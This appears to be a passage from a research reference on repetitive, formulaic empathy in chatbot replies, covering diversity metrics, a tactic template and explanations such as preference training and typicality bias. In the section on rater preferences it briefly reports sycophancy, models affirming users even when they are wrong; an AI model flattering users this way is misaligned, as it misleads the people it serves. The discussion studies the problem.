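Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and Distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of neighbouring words. If a chatbot replies "I understand your feelings" four times, only 4 of the 16 words are different, so Distinct-1 is 0.25. If the same line opens four replies of 20 words each and no other word is repeated, 68 of the 80 words are different, so Distinct-1 is 0.85. Every reply still contains the stock line, but it hardly lowers the score.

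A repeated pattern doesn't lower the score if the words change. "You sound sad. Try walking." and "That seems frightening. Consider calling her." both name a feeling and then give advice, but they have no words in common, so together they get the maximum score of 1.

Zhao and colleagues report a Distinct-1 score of 4.17% for ChatGPT, against 0.69% for the best older system, and a Distinct-2 score of 23.23%, against 3.87%. The older systems set a low standard, so a model can be much more varied than they were and still be predictable. When a user wrote that a car had killed their dog, several of the older systems gave the same reply, "Oh no! I am so sorry to hear that." ChatGPT said it was sorry for the loss, added that losing a beloved pet can be incredibly hard, and asked whether the user wanted to talk.

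The length of ChatGPT's replies does not explain its lead. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because a longer text reuses more common words. ChatGPT's replies averaged about 22 tokens and the older systems' about 15, so their length lowered ChatGPT's score. Distinct-n also falls as more replies are scored together, for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues took the older systems' scores from the original papers and do not report how many ChatGPT replies they scored. Using fewer replies than those papers did would have raised ChatGPT's score.

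Liu and colleagues correct for length by dividing the number of different words by the number expected in a text of that length if every vocabulary word were equally likely. For a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words, the expected number is V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]. They tested the correction on ten dialogue systems whose variety people had judged. On everyday conversations, it raised the measure's rank correlation with those judgments from 0.42 to 0.62.

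The corrected score is still based only on words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked instead for repeated sequences of parts of speech, such as a pronoun followed by a verb and an adjective. They found more of this repetition in text from models than in comparable human text. Their method can detect a sentence pattern even when its words change, but it can't detect a template of empathic tactics.

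A higher Distinct-n isn't always better. In Chen and colleagues' patient chatbot, Distinct-1 fell from 42.6% to 37.3% after the revision. They took this as an improvement, because people use a smaller range of words in casual speech than in writing.

### Better advice, less empathy

Zhao and colleagues also had three annotators compare single replies from ChatGPT and an older system, EmpSOA, on 100 pairs. ChatGPT was more empathic in 54% of the judgments, EmpSOA in 8%, and the rest were ties. In their written analysis, they describe the two systems as comparable in empathy, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

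In live conversation, ChatGPT did worse on empathy than MISC, a much smaller system. Tu, Li and colleagues (*MISC*, 2022) trained it on conversations in which crowdworkers who had learned the basics of emotional support helped people with their problems. At each turn, MISC uses a separate commonsense model to guess the person's state of mind. It then weights eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting a feeling or making a suggestion, and writes a reply that blends them. It has 90 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is very few for a language model.

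One professional annotator played the person in need of help in 89 dialogues and talked to both ChatGPT and MISC. The annotator preferred ChatGPT overall in 65 dialogues and MISC in 12, with 12 ties. The annotator rated ChatGPT's suggestions better in 73 dialogues and worse in 3. On empathy, the annotator preferred MISC in 40 dialogues and ChatGPT in 16, with 33 ties.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to ChatGPT offering advice and coping strategies as soon as it had identified the problem, without giving enough comfort first. They expected that a better prompt could delay the advice, but they did not test one.

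The empathy result is unlikely to be due to chance in which dialogues were used. If the two sides were evenly matched, a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 40, leaving out ties, would occur only about once in 500 tries. But all 89 verdicts came from one person. Someone who wants practical help might find quick advice considerate, and more dialogues judged by the same annotator would not reveal such a preference. Zhao and colleagues caution that such a small group may not share the preferences of a wider public.

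ChatGPT beat one specialised system in single replies and lost to another in conversation. The two comparisons also differed in the source of the dialogues and the annotators, so the length of the exchange may not be the reason for this apparent brittleness.

### How the review reports these experiments

The 2024 review by Sorin and colleagues, which made the two experiments widely known, describes the repetition accurately but gets several other details wrong or leaves out context. Its abstract gives a mean empathy rating of 3.43 out of 4 for Chen and colleagues' chatbots. That is the highest of three scores for ChatGPT and belongs to the version without the checklist. The review's table indicates that it is a maximum by using "up to". Only the 14 volunteers rated empathy, although the table implies that both patients and psychiatrists did. The 11 psychiatrists rated the simulated patient.

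The review also reports that the chatbots asked fewer in-depth questions than physicians. This is true of questions about exactly how a symptom shows itself, but Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and psychiatrists asked about duration and causes about equally often. They also found that the psychiatrists used empathic strategies less often than the chatbots, which the review does not mention. The psychiatrists attributed this to the short time they have in real clinics and to talking to a machine.

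Sorin and colleagues' figures for the second experiment are more misleading. People preferred ChatGPT's replies to MISC's in 16 of 89 dialogues, or 18%. They preferred MISC's in 45%, and the remaining 37% were ties. Sorin and colleagues report the count of 16 as 16%, and someone who sees only that figure would naturally assume that MISC won the other 84%. They also list a sample of 100 with three readers, but those details belong to the comparison with EmpSOA.

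The most consequential slip concerns which chatbot forgot its instructions. The chatbot playing a psychiatrist overused empathic phrases, while the one playing a patient forgot instructions. Sorin and colleagues report both faults in one sentence, writing that the chatbots "sometimes forgot initial instructions" and overused empathic phrases, which reads as if one empathic chatbot had both faults. The table in their 2023 version gives the same impression, because it mentions the patient chatbots only in connection with inaccurate symptoms.

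The instructions that faded told the model to be vague, moody and uncooperative. Developers train chatbots to be clear, polite and helpful, so these instructions may fade sooner than an instruction to be kind would. Later experiments test instruction drift in longer conversations more directly.

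## How formulaic are the replies?

Gueorguieva and colleagues counted how often replies repeat a pattern, which the teams that first noticed ChatGPT repeating itself had not done. In 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people, they labelled what each part of a reply does for the reader, which measures of repeated words such as Distinct-n can't show. Most of the model replies fitted one template, unlike most of the human replies. But the template is looser than it looks, and some of the difference comes from who the people were and what they were asked to write.

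### The ten tactics

The team took its first list of tactics from psychological research on empathy, social support and active listening. Three raters then revised the list as they labelled replies. They wanted tactics that a reader can point to in a text. "Active listening" was too vague, for example, but asking a question or restating what someone said was specific enough. The final list has ten tactics, and the template uses seven of them, each with its own letter.

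| Tactic | Letter in the template | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | The writer's own feelings or reactions | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation | V | Reassuring the person or treating their feelings as normal | "You're not overreacting" |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restating or interpreting the person's situation | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
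| Advice | A | Something the person could do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | Facts or resources | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Empowerment | E | Praise for the person's strength, worth or ability | "You are going to get through this" |
| Reappraisal | R | Another way to see the situation | "That was out of your control" |
| Self-disclosure | None | The writer's own experience | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
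| Assistance | None | An offer of the writer's own help | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |
| Questioning | None | A request to hear more | "How are you feeling?" |

Each reply becomes a string of letters, which stand for tactics. One sentence can contain several tactics. For example, "I'm sorry that you've been feeling stuck" is an emotional expression followed by a paraphrase. If a writer uses the same tactic several times in a row, the raters count it once, so three consecutive tips become a single A.

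On a test set of 100 replies, the raters' agreement on tactics was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed less on exact sequences. Turning one rater's string into another's took an average of 3.68 changes, and the strings averaged 10.6 letters. The team dropped some tactics because they were rare, including thanks, terms of endearment and religious phrases such as "Praying for you". The people who wrote for the first study came mainly from North America and Europe, so the list may miss kinds of support that are common elsewhere.

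### Two sets of replies

For the first study, the team chose 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. They hired 33 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field, left out six of them because of formatting problems, and kept 290 replies from the other 27. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 each answered every post, adding 303 replies. Raters labelled all the replies by hand.

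The second study used 1,000 other Reddit posts. The human replies were the top-voted comments of at least 100 words, written between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B wrote 2,962 replies in total, because a Microsoft content filter blocked GPT-4o's replies to 38 posts. This was too much text to label by hand, so the team used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label it.

In the first study, people and models used about the same number of different tactics per reply, between 5.1 and 5.5 on average, but the models used the same ones nearly every time. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in all of its replies, gave advice in 96%, gave information in 94% and validated in 90%. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were similar.

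The freelancers also paraphrased in 91% of their replies and gave advice in 89%. The order of tactics from most to least common was almost the same for people and models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models differed more clearly from people in what they left out. GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 6% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 11% and Qwen2.5 in 1%. They offered personal help in 0%, 11% and 1%, respectively. None of them disclosed an experience of its own, whereas 17% of the human replies did. The lack of disclosure is easier to defend than the lack of questions, since many people would find it strange or deceptive for a program to claim personal experiences.

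### The template, letter by letter

The template is a regular expression, a formula that programmers use to search for patterns in text. Its opening pattern is:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The `^` marks the start of the reply. `X?` allows at most one emotional expression. `[PV]+` requires one or more paraphrases or validations, in any order. `[XE]?` allows at most one emotional expression or word of encouragement. `[AIP]+` requires one or more pieces of advice, information or paraphrase, in any order.

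The constructed reply about the missed call, from the first section of this reference, fits as follows:

1. "I'm so sorry about your dad" is an emotional expression, which `X?` allows.
2. "He rang that afternoon and you didn't pick up" is a paraphrase and "anyone would keep going over that" is a validation. Both belong to `[PV]+`.
3. Nothing in the reply corresponds to `[XE]?`, which is optional.
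4. "You could write down what you would have said to him" is advice and "many grieving people find that such a letter helps" is information. Both belong to `[AIP]+`.

The reply's string is XPVAI, and the opening pattern matches all of it. If the writer had asked "What was he like?" just before the advice, the match would have failed, because the pattern doesn't allow a question there.

For longer replies, the team added four more parts, `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`, which alternate comfort with advice and information. A reply fits the full template if its letters follow the whole sequence, starting with the first letter. A reply that ends sooner also fits if a shorter version of the template accounts for every letter.

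Gueorguieva and colleagues report two measures. Coverage across replies is the share of replies that fit the template. Coverage within replies is the share of a reply's letters that the template accounts for, averaged over only the replies that fit. The full template covers 80.8% of GPT-4 Turbo's reply to the person enraged by a video game, because the reply continues after the template ends.

| Writer | Opening pattern: across | Opening pattern: within | Full template: across | Full template: within |
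|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers (first study) | 61.0% | 46.7% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 50.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 58.3% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 60.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit users (second study) | 11.7% | 44.8% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 49.8% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 55.1% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 35.6% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

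Coverage within replies is similar for people and models because it is measured only on replies that fit the template. Coverage across replies differs much more. The full template fits 83–90% of model replies and 40% of human replies in the first study, and 60–83% of model replies and 6% of human replies in the second.

### What the template tests

The later parts of the template restrict a reply less than they seem to. The sets `[AIP]` and `[VXER]` have no letter in common, so any sequence of the seven tactics they cover divides into alternating stretches of the two sets. Once a reply has matched the opening pattern, it can therefore fail the full template only if the writer asks a question, discloses an experience or offers help before the template ends.

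The template doesn't require advice either. Paraphrasing belongs to both `[PV]` and `[AIP]`, so a validation followed by a paraphrase is enough to match the opening pattern. Llama 3.3 gave advice in 54.6% of its replies and information in 19.6%, so at most 74.2% contained either one. But 82.9% fitted the full template, so at least 8.7% fitted it with neither. "Comfort first, then advice" fairly describes many of the replies, but not all those that fit the template.

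The share of freelancers' replies that fit falls from 61% for the opening pattern to 40% for the full template, so about a fifth of their replies began as a model's would and then included a question, a disclosure or an offer of help. The models' share falls by only one to seven percentage points. To find out how much the order of tactics matters, rather than the choice of them, researchers could shuffle the letters that stand for tactics within each reply and count how many replies still fit.

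The looseness makes the second study more trustworthy, because many labelling errors can't change the result. The team compared Claude's labels with human ones using F1, a score that combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Claude averaged 0.70 out of a possible 1, and did worst on reappraisal (0.45), emotional expression (0.57) and validation (0.59). But after the opening, mistaking one of the seven tactics for another doesn't affect whether a reply fits. Only the labels for questioning, self-disclosure and assistance matter there, and Claude scored 0.81, 0.83 and 0.91 on them.

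### How well the comparison with people holds up

The team built the template from the first study's replies, using a computer search and their own reading to find formulas with high coverage of both kinds. The 83–90% was therefore measured on the same replies used to build the template. The second study is a fairer test because its posts and models were new, and the template still fitted most model replies. Qwen's figure fell the most, from 90% to 60%.

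The 6% shows that Reddit users rarely write like the models, but they may have a pattern of their own, such as telling their story and then giving advice. Nobody fitted a template to the human replies in the same way.

Self-disclosure may partly explain the low human figure, because 68% of the Reddit comments included it and the template has no place for it. But it can't be the whole explanation. Even if all the comments that fitted the template came from the 32% without self-disclosure, only about 20% of that group would fit, far below the 60% for Qwen3. The same calculation for the freelancers gives at most 49%.

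The team also asked the freelancers to write as a close friend of the person, with no target length, but told the models to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words. A close friend has more reason to offer help or mention a shared experience, so giving the models the freelancers' instruction might have made their replies less uniform. The word limit probably matters less, because GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234 words, the same as the freelancers, and 83% of its replies still fitted the pattern.

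The comparison is also uneven because each model is in a sense a single writer, while the human replies come from 27 freelancers or a large crowd of Reddit users. A crowd will look varied even if each person in it has firm habits. Each freelancer wrote at least ten replies, so researchers could compare one person's replies with one model's. But the three models in each study came from different companies and still wrote alike, which three people chosen at random probably wouldn't. The team also had no strict safeguard against freelancers using AI. If some did, the true human figure in the first study is probably below 40%.

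Zhan and colleagues avoid the crowd problem by comparing consecutive turns within a conversation, where the supporter stays the same. As the first section described, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat carried a tactic over to the next turn about twice as often as people did. A tactic that appears in most turns will often appear twice in a row by chance, so they also measured how often a tactic appeared after a turn without it. Whether the previous turn had used the tactic made a large difference for models but little for people, so the frequency of the tactics does not explain the repetition.

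The models in these conversations asked questions in 25–34% of turns, compared with 42% for people. The models asked questions much less often in single replies to Reddit posts, perhaps because a question makes more sense when someone can answer it. Zhan and colleagues also found that a common software measure of similarity in meaning scored consecutive human turns (0.87) and consecutive model turns (0.86) almost the same, so a developer who relied on it would miss the models' repetition. The human conversations came from a different collection, though, so the people seeking support may have had different needs.

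### Whether newer models give less advice

Between the two studies, the share of replies that gave advice fell from 96% for GPT-4 Turbo to 55% for GPT-4o, from 89% for Llama 3.1 to 55% for Llama 3.3, and from 99% for Qwen2.5 to 81% for Qwen3. The newer models also gave information less often. Paraphrasing stayed above 95% in all three newer models, and validation stayed at about 90% or higher.

The posts and the labeller changed at the same time as the models, so the fall in advice doesn't show that developers taught the newer models to hold back. The second set of posts came partly from forums for confessions and venting, where people may not want advice. The Reddit users also gave less advice than the freelancers had. Claude labelled advice fairly accurately, with an F1 of 0.84, so labelling errors alone are unlikely to account for a fall of 40 points. Running the older models on the newer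 posts would separate the effect of the posts from that of the models.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The newest models that Gueorguieva and colleagues applied the template to are GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, and companies have since replaced all three. Two studies of later models labelled replies in other ways.

In *HEART*, Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) took 300 unfinished conversations between a person in distress and a supporter. People from a pool of twelve, including clinicians, wrote the supporter's next message, and so did models such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each message was to be one to three sentences long. A model then labelled each message with whichever of 15 support strategies it used, and these labels agreed well with human ones (an F1 of 0.86).

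Iyer and colleagues conclude that models rely on a narrower set of strategies than people, mainly reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. Their figures measure how evenly writers use the strategies, not how many they use. The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for people, while among the model families it ranged from 71 points for Llama to 80 for GPT and Claude. A model that validated in 85% of its messages and reframed a negative thought in 5% would have a gap of 80 points, even if it used all 15 strategies.

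The models were prompted to acknowledge feelings, while people were instructed to use a natural tone and respect boundaries, which may have widened the gap. HEART is evidence that models from 2025 still rely heavily on a few moves when a developer asks them to acknowledge feelings, but they might differ less from people under identical instructions.

Iyer and colleagues used a model to make the distressed person's messages hostile in 20 of the 300 conversations. People more often responded by naming the tension or setting a boundary, while the models tended to keep reassuring and solving problems. This is close to a fair test of brittleness. The leading models beat the human baseline on the ordinary conversations but only matched it on the hostile ones. But 20 conversations is a small sample, and Iyer and colleagues also describe the overall scores on the two sets as similar.

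Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) analysed even more recent replies in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*. In June 2026, they sent 54 messages about everyday emotional difficulties to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no system prompt. Two coders with clinical training sorted the content of the 162 replies into categories without knowing which model had written each one.

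| What the reply contained | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgment or validation | 89.5% |
| Suggestions for handling the emotion | 84.6% |
| An interpretation of why the person felt that way | 67.3% |
| Practical suggestions | 49.4% |
| Questions or invitations to reflect | 35.2% |
| A name for an emotion that the person had not mentioned | 32.1% |

Validation and suggestions are about as common in these models as in the older ones, but the models differ in how often they ask questions. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a question or invited reflection in two-thirds of its replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in fewer than one in ten. Judging from the totals, GPT-5.5 did so in roughly a third. Gemini instead often told people what they were feeling, which GPT-5.5 and Opus did in only about 20% of replies.

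Opus would probably score low on the template for that reason alone. A short reply that validates, paraphrases, gives advice and closes with a question doesn't match the full template, because the question comes before the template is complete. But a model that always replied in that order would be just as predictable as GPT-4 Turbo. To measure how formulaic the newer models are, researchers would need a new template fitted to their replies, and Notsu and colleagues did not record the order of the categories.

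Their study is also limited because it has no human replies for comparison and the coders did not calculate how well they agreed. The same three models also wrote the test messages, which may state emotions more clearly and coherently than a distressed person would. Notsu and colleagues cite Scholich and colleagues (2025), who found that chatbots offered suggestions over twice as often as licensed therapists, but invited people to say more only about half as often.

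### Generic content in a specific case

Generic content is a separate fault from a fixed template, and a study of cancer information gives an example. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs* (Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini between April and August 2025. The researchers wrote five questions in the voice of an adolescent or young adult being treated for melanoma that had spread, and took the topics from a survey of young people with melanoma. They asked each chatbot every question five times, which gave 75 replies.

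The replies often gave general advice for adults, or a shallow list where a young patient needed an explanation. All three chatbots often recommended avoiding the sun and using sunscreen. Jafarnia and colleagues point out that this advice does not apply to every patient, particularly those with darker skin. The questions did not mention skin colour, so the chatbots could not tailor the advice, but they could have asked about it or said whom the advice was for. The study doesn't report how many replies were generic.

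The replies were warmer when the question mentioned an emotion. Two medical students scored ChatGPT's emotional responsiveness at 7.5 out of 10 for a question that mentioned worry about the cancer spreading, and at 3.7 for one about long-term hormone changes. A young person asking about hormones may be frightened too, but the chatbots rarely responded to unstated distress. The scores for Copilot and Gemini are less reliable because their published averages and spreads are identical to two decimal places for four of the five questions, which looks like a copying error.

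### Counts of stock lines in current models

Replies can follow a fixed set of moves and still use a varied vocabulary. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared answers from three language models with answers from therapists. The models' answers had a higher ratio of different words to total words, even though they were longer, which usually lowers the ratio. The models also used more hedging words. The word ratio doesn't measure how often stock lines recur, so those need to be counted separately.

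Developers acknowledge that their models have stock lines. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model in March 2026, it admitted in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the previous version could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. It promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." In its main example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model's reply opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", while the new model's opens with the observation that a lot of people struggle with dating there.

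OpenAI presents this as going straight to the answer. The stock line is gone, but the new opening still counts as validation under the coding guide that Gueorguieva and colleagues used, because it treats the user's difficulty as normal. OpenAI gives no figures for how often either model used such lines. A TechRadar journalist tried five prompts on both versions and found that the awkward caveats had not completely disappeared (*These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of "cringe"*).

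Nobody seems to have published a count of comforting phrases in current models' replies. For *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence up to 1 October 2026 on models from eight developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They found few comparable measurements of any verbal habit in the newest releases, and they present no count of comforting phrases. Most of the evidence they found on current models was user comments, which were mixed. Some users found Opus 5.5 less formulaic than earlier models, while one user of a preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro complained of recurring dialogue and praise over about 500 role-play messages. Such comments can't show how common a habit is, because nobody knows how many conversations went without it.

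Wu and colleagues also propose measuring both the share of replies that contain a given phrase and the share of all replies in which human raters judge the phrase unnecessary or out of place. If 60 of 200 replies contain "I'm so sorry" and raters object to it in 15 of them, the two figures are 30% and 7.5%. The second figure matters because "I'm so sorry" is an ordinary thing to say to someone whose father has died. For the same reason, they want researchers to compare the models with people writing for the same purpose. They also want researchers to report length, since a longer reply has more room for any phrase.

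## Why do models settle on the same comforting lines?

Gueorguieva and colleagues found the same template in models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, so one company's mistake is unlikely to explain it. The four main candidate explanations are that sympathetic phrases are common in the text models learn from, that preference training makes well-liked replies more frequent, that models fall back on a few kinds of support whatever the person needs, and that developers' safety rules may reward careful sympathy. Several of these could be true at once, but the evidence is uneven. Some comes from empathic replies and some only from other kinds of text, and the safety-rule explanation is still conjecture.

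### Condolences are likely text

When someone writes that their father has died, a model that picks likely tokens will often open its reply with "I'm so sorry for your loss", because so many people have written it. This can happen without preference training. The older chatbots that gave identical condolences for a dead dog had learned mainly by imitating example dialogues. They are evidence for this cause in empathic replies, though they were much weaker than current systems.

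How common a phrase is in human writing can't alone explain why a model would be more repetitive than the people it learned from. If a third of human condolences began with "I'm so sorry for your loss", a model that reproduced human probabilities exactly would begin a third of its own that way, and the rest would be as varied as people's.

Some of the extra repetition may come from how developers run the model. Many discard the least probable tokens, as Bollepally and colleagues did. Many also lower a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares each possible token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. But in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) kept the temperature at 1, discarded only the least likely tokens, and still got very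 similar answers from each model.

The prompt also narrows the choice, because a model told to act as a peer supporter is likely to write what peer supporters usually write. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest a more general reason, that models compress their training data and learn to reproduce its patterns, but they did not test this.

### How preference training changes the probabilities

Researchers call a reply's predicted rating in preference training its reward. The standard method looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started from. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has a known exact solution:

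trained probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies to a message add up to 1. When β is small, a small difference in reward causes a large change in probability. Real training only approximates this solution.

Suppose the starting model has three opening lines for a condolence, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If raters like all three equally, the reward multiplies each probability by the same factor, so they are unchanged once rescaled to sum to 1. If raters give the second line a reward 0.1 higher than the others and β is 0.1, its probability is multiplied by e, about 2.72, before rescaling. After rescaling, its probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.54, and it is now the most common line.

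Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also reward text for being familiar, which they call typicality bias. They point to psychological research which found that people like things they have met before and judge easily read text to be better. They write the reward as:

reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

The starting probability measures how familiar the text is, and α measures how much raters favour familiarity. Putting this reward into the solution adds a factor of exp(α × log(starting probability) ÷ β), which is the starting probability raised to the power α ÷ β. Combined with the starting probability already there, this gives:

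trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

If α is above zero, the power is above 1. When α equals β, the power is 2. If three equally good lines have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, squaring them gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

| Line | Starting model | Raters like the second line more | Raters favour familiar text, power 2 | Raters favour familiar text, power 5 |
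|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry for your loss" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| "My heart goes out to you" | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| "What an awful week" | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A preference for familiar text and a preference for a particular line both lead to repetition. The first always favours the line that was already most common, even when others are just as good, while the second can make any line the most common. An experiment could look for this difference.

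### Whether raters favour familiar text

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a collection of answers to general requests that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores, and used two models that had not yet had preference training to calculate how probable each answer was. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with α estimated at 0.57 for one model and 0.65 for the other. An answer one standard deviation more probable than the other in its pair had 42–47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

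Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear answer is probably more predictable and more useful than a muddled one, so part of the estimate may reflect good writing, which raters ought to reward.

The estimate also can't go straight into the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* measures familiarity as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of n tokens, the power is therefore 1 + α ÷ (n × β). With an α of 0.57 and 100 tokens, this is 1.06 if β is 0.1, and 1.57 if β is 0.01. Even a power of 1.06 matters for whole replies, because their probabilities differ enormously. A reply that was a billion times more likely than another would become about three billion times more likely. But the effect could be much weaker than in the example with a power of 2.

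The evidence that later training narrows output, whatever the reason, is firmer. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that later training made creative writing less diverse. The effect seems to depend on the stage of training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training a model to imitate examples could make its output less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. It also notes that earlier studies had shown that preference training reduces variety.

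Reward models, which score answers during training, may add to the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. When people rated answers about equally, the models' scores matched the human ratings less well. If a reward model scores one of several equally good condolences slightly higher, training will favour it even though it is no better than the others. The finding is weaker than it looks, though, because correlations usually fall when scores are close together, even if the model is no worse at scoring those answers.

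All these measurements of typicality bias come from general requests or creative writing. For comforting replies, there are only hints of it. People rate formulaic replies highly, as the earlier sections showed. Gueorguieva and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users even when the users are wrong. People prefer sycophantic models, which makes the tendency hard to train out, and constant validation may persist for the same reason. Neither hint shows whether raters like these replies because they are familiar or because they are kind.

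### The same kind of support at every moment

A model offering support can use different strategies, such as questioning or reassurance. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, described a preference bias in which models overuse certain strategies whatever the conversation calls for. This would also encourage stock lines, because a supporter can reassure almost anyone with the same sentence, while a useful question about a missed phone call has to mention the call.

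*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the bias in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One test used ESConv, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers supported each other using eight strategies. With an ordinary prompt, the models' choices rarely matched the human supporter's, with F1 scores of about 8 out of 100. This standard is harsh because more than one strategy can suit a given moment. The models' bias scores, which measure how far their choices depart from an ideal balance of strategies, were 2.34 for Llama and 2.22 for Qwen.

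Zhou and colleagues propose that the bias starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. On this view, a model knows some strategies poorly and falls back on the ones it knows well. The researchers gave each model the same conversation several times and counted how often it chose the human supporter's strategy. Training on only the conversations where it sometimes chose that strategy produced less bias than training on all of them. This shows that the choice of examples matters, but not when the bias arose, because both models had already been through the later stages of training.

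Their results for prompts with examples are also hard to explain by a simple lack of knowledge. Adding two example conversations to the prompt cut Llama's bias on ESConv from 2.34 to 0.81, so the model could use other strategies when the prompt showed them. On a second collection, ExTES, the same change barely reduced the bias, from 3.85 to 3.81.

Zhou and colleagues' figures show that ordinary training on example conversations reduced the bias toward a few strategies for both models on both collections, compared with an ordinary prompt. They write that the training increased the bias, but the figures show this only for ESConv, and only compared with some prompts that included examples or asked the model to revise its answer. Imitating human supporters therefore doesn't seem to cause this bias.

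Preference training doesn't have to cause the bias either. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on preferences between strategies at particular turns of a conversation. The models chose strategies more accurately and with less bias than after ordinary training on examples. The result may depend on what the preferences compare. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) notes that existing methods often guide a model with a prompt or a judgment of the whole dialogue, which gives it little information about when to change strategy.

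Researchers have shown this bias in emotional conversations, but it only partly explains the stock lines. Saying that a model reassures people too often because it is biased towards reassurance mostly restates the problem. The bias could itself come from the model's tendency to produce likely text, from preference training, or from both. These experiments also used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the scores may not hold for the far larger models behind current commercial chatbots.

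### Cautious guidelines

Developers have good reasons to want generic sympathy, because a more specific reply might guess wrong and hurt the person. Suggesting professional help is also cautious when a company can't see how much danger someone is in. If a developer instructs raters in its guidelines to prefer such replies, they earn higher rewards and training makes them more common. The guidelines would then partly explain the rewards in the formula, and their effect would look like a liking for particular lines.

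This explanation is a conjecture with only indirect support. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the complete absence of self-disclosure in the first three models they tested may be a deliberate design choice. GPT-4 Turbo ends its list of tips for the person enraged by a video game by recommending a therapist or counsellor, but a thoughtful friend might do the same after reading about self-harm. OpenAI's effort to remove phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." shows that a company can target stock lines, but not that it introduced them deliberately.

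Notsu and colleagues tested three models without a system prompt, and most of the replies still acknowledged or validated the person's feelings. A cautious system prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation. If guidelines caused this, they probably did so through training. A published guideline would show what a developer wanted, but measuring its effect would require comparing models trained with and without it.

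### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang and colleagues tested how similar different models' answers are. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests for things like mottos, metaphors and product descriptions, reported 25 of the models in detail, and generated 50 answers per request from each model. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the maximum.

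Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but suggest that companies may share data sources or train their models on text that other models wrote.

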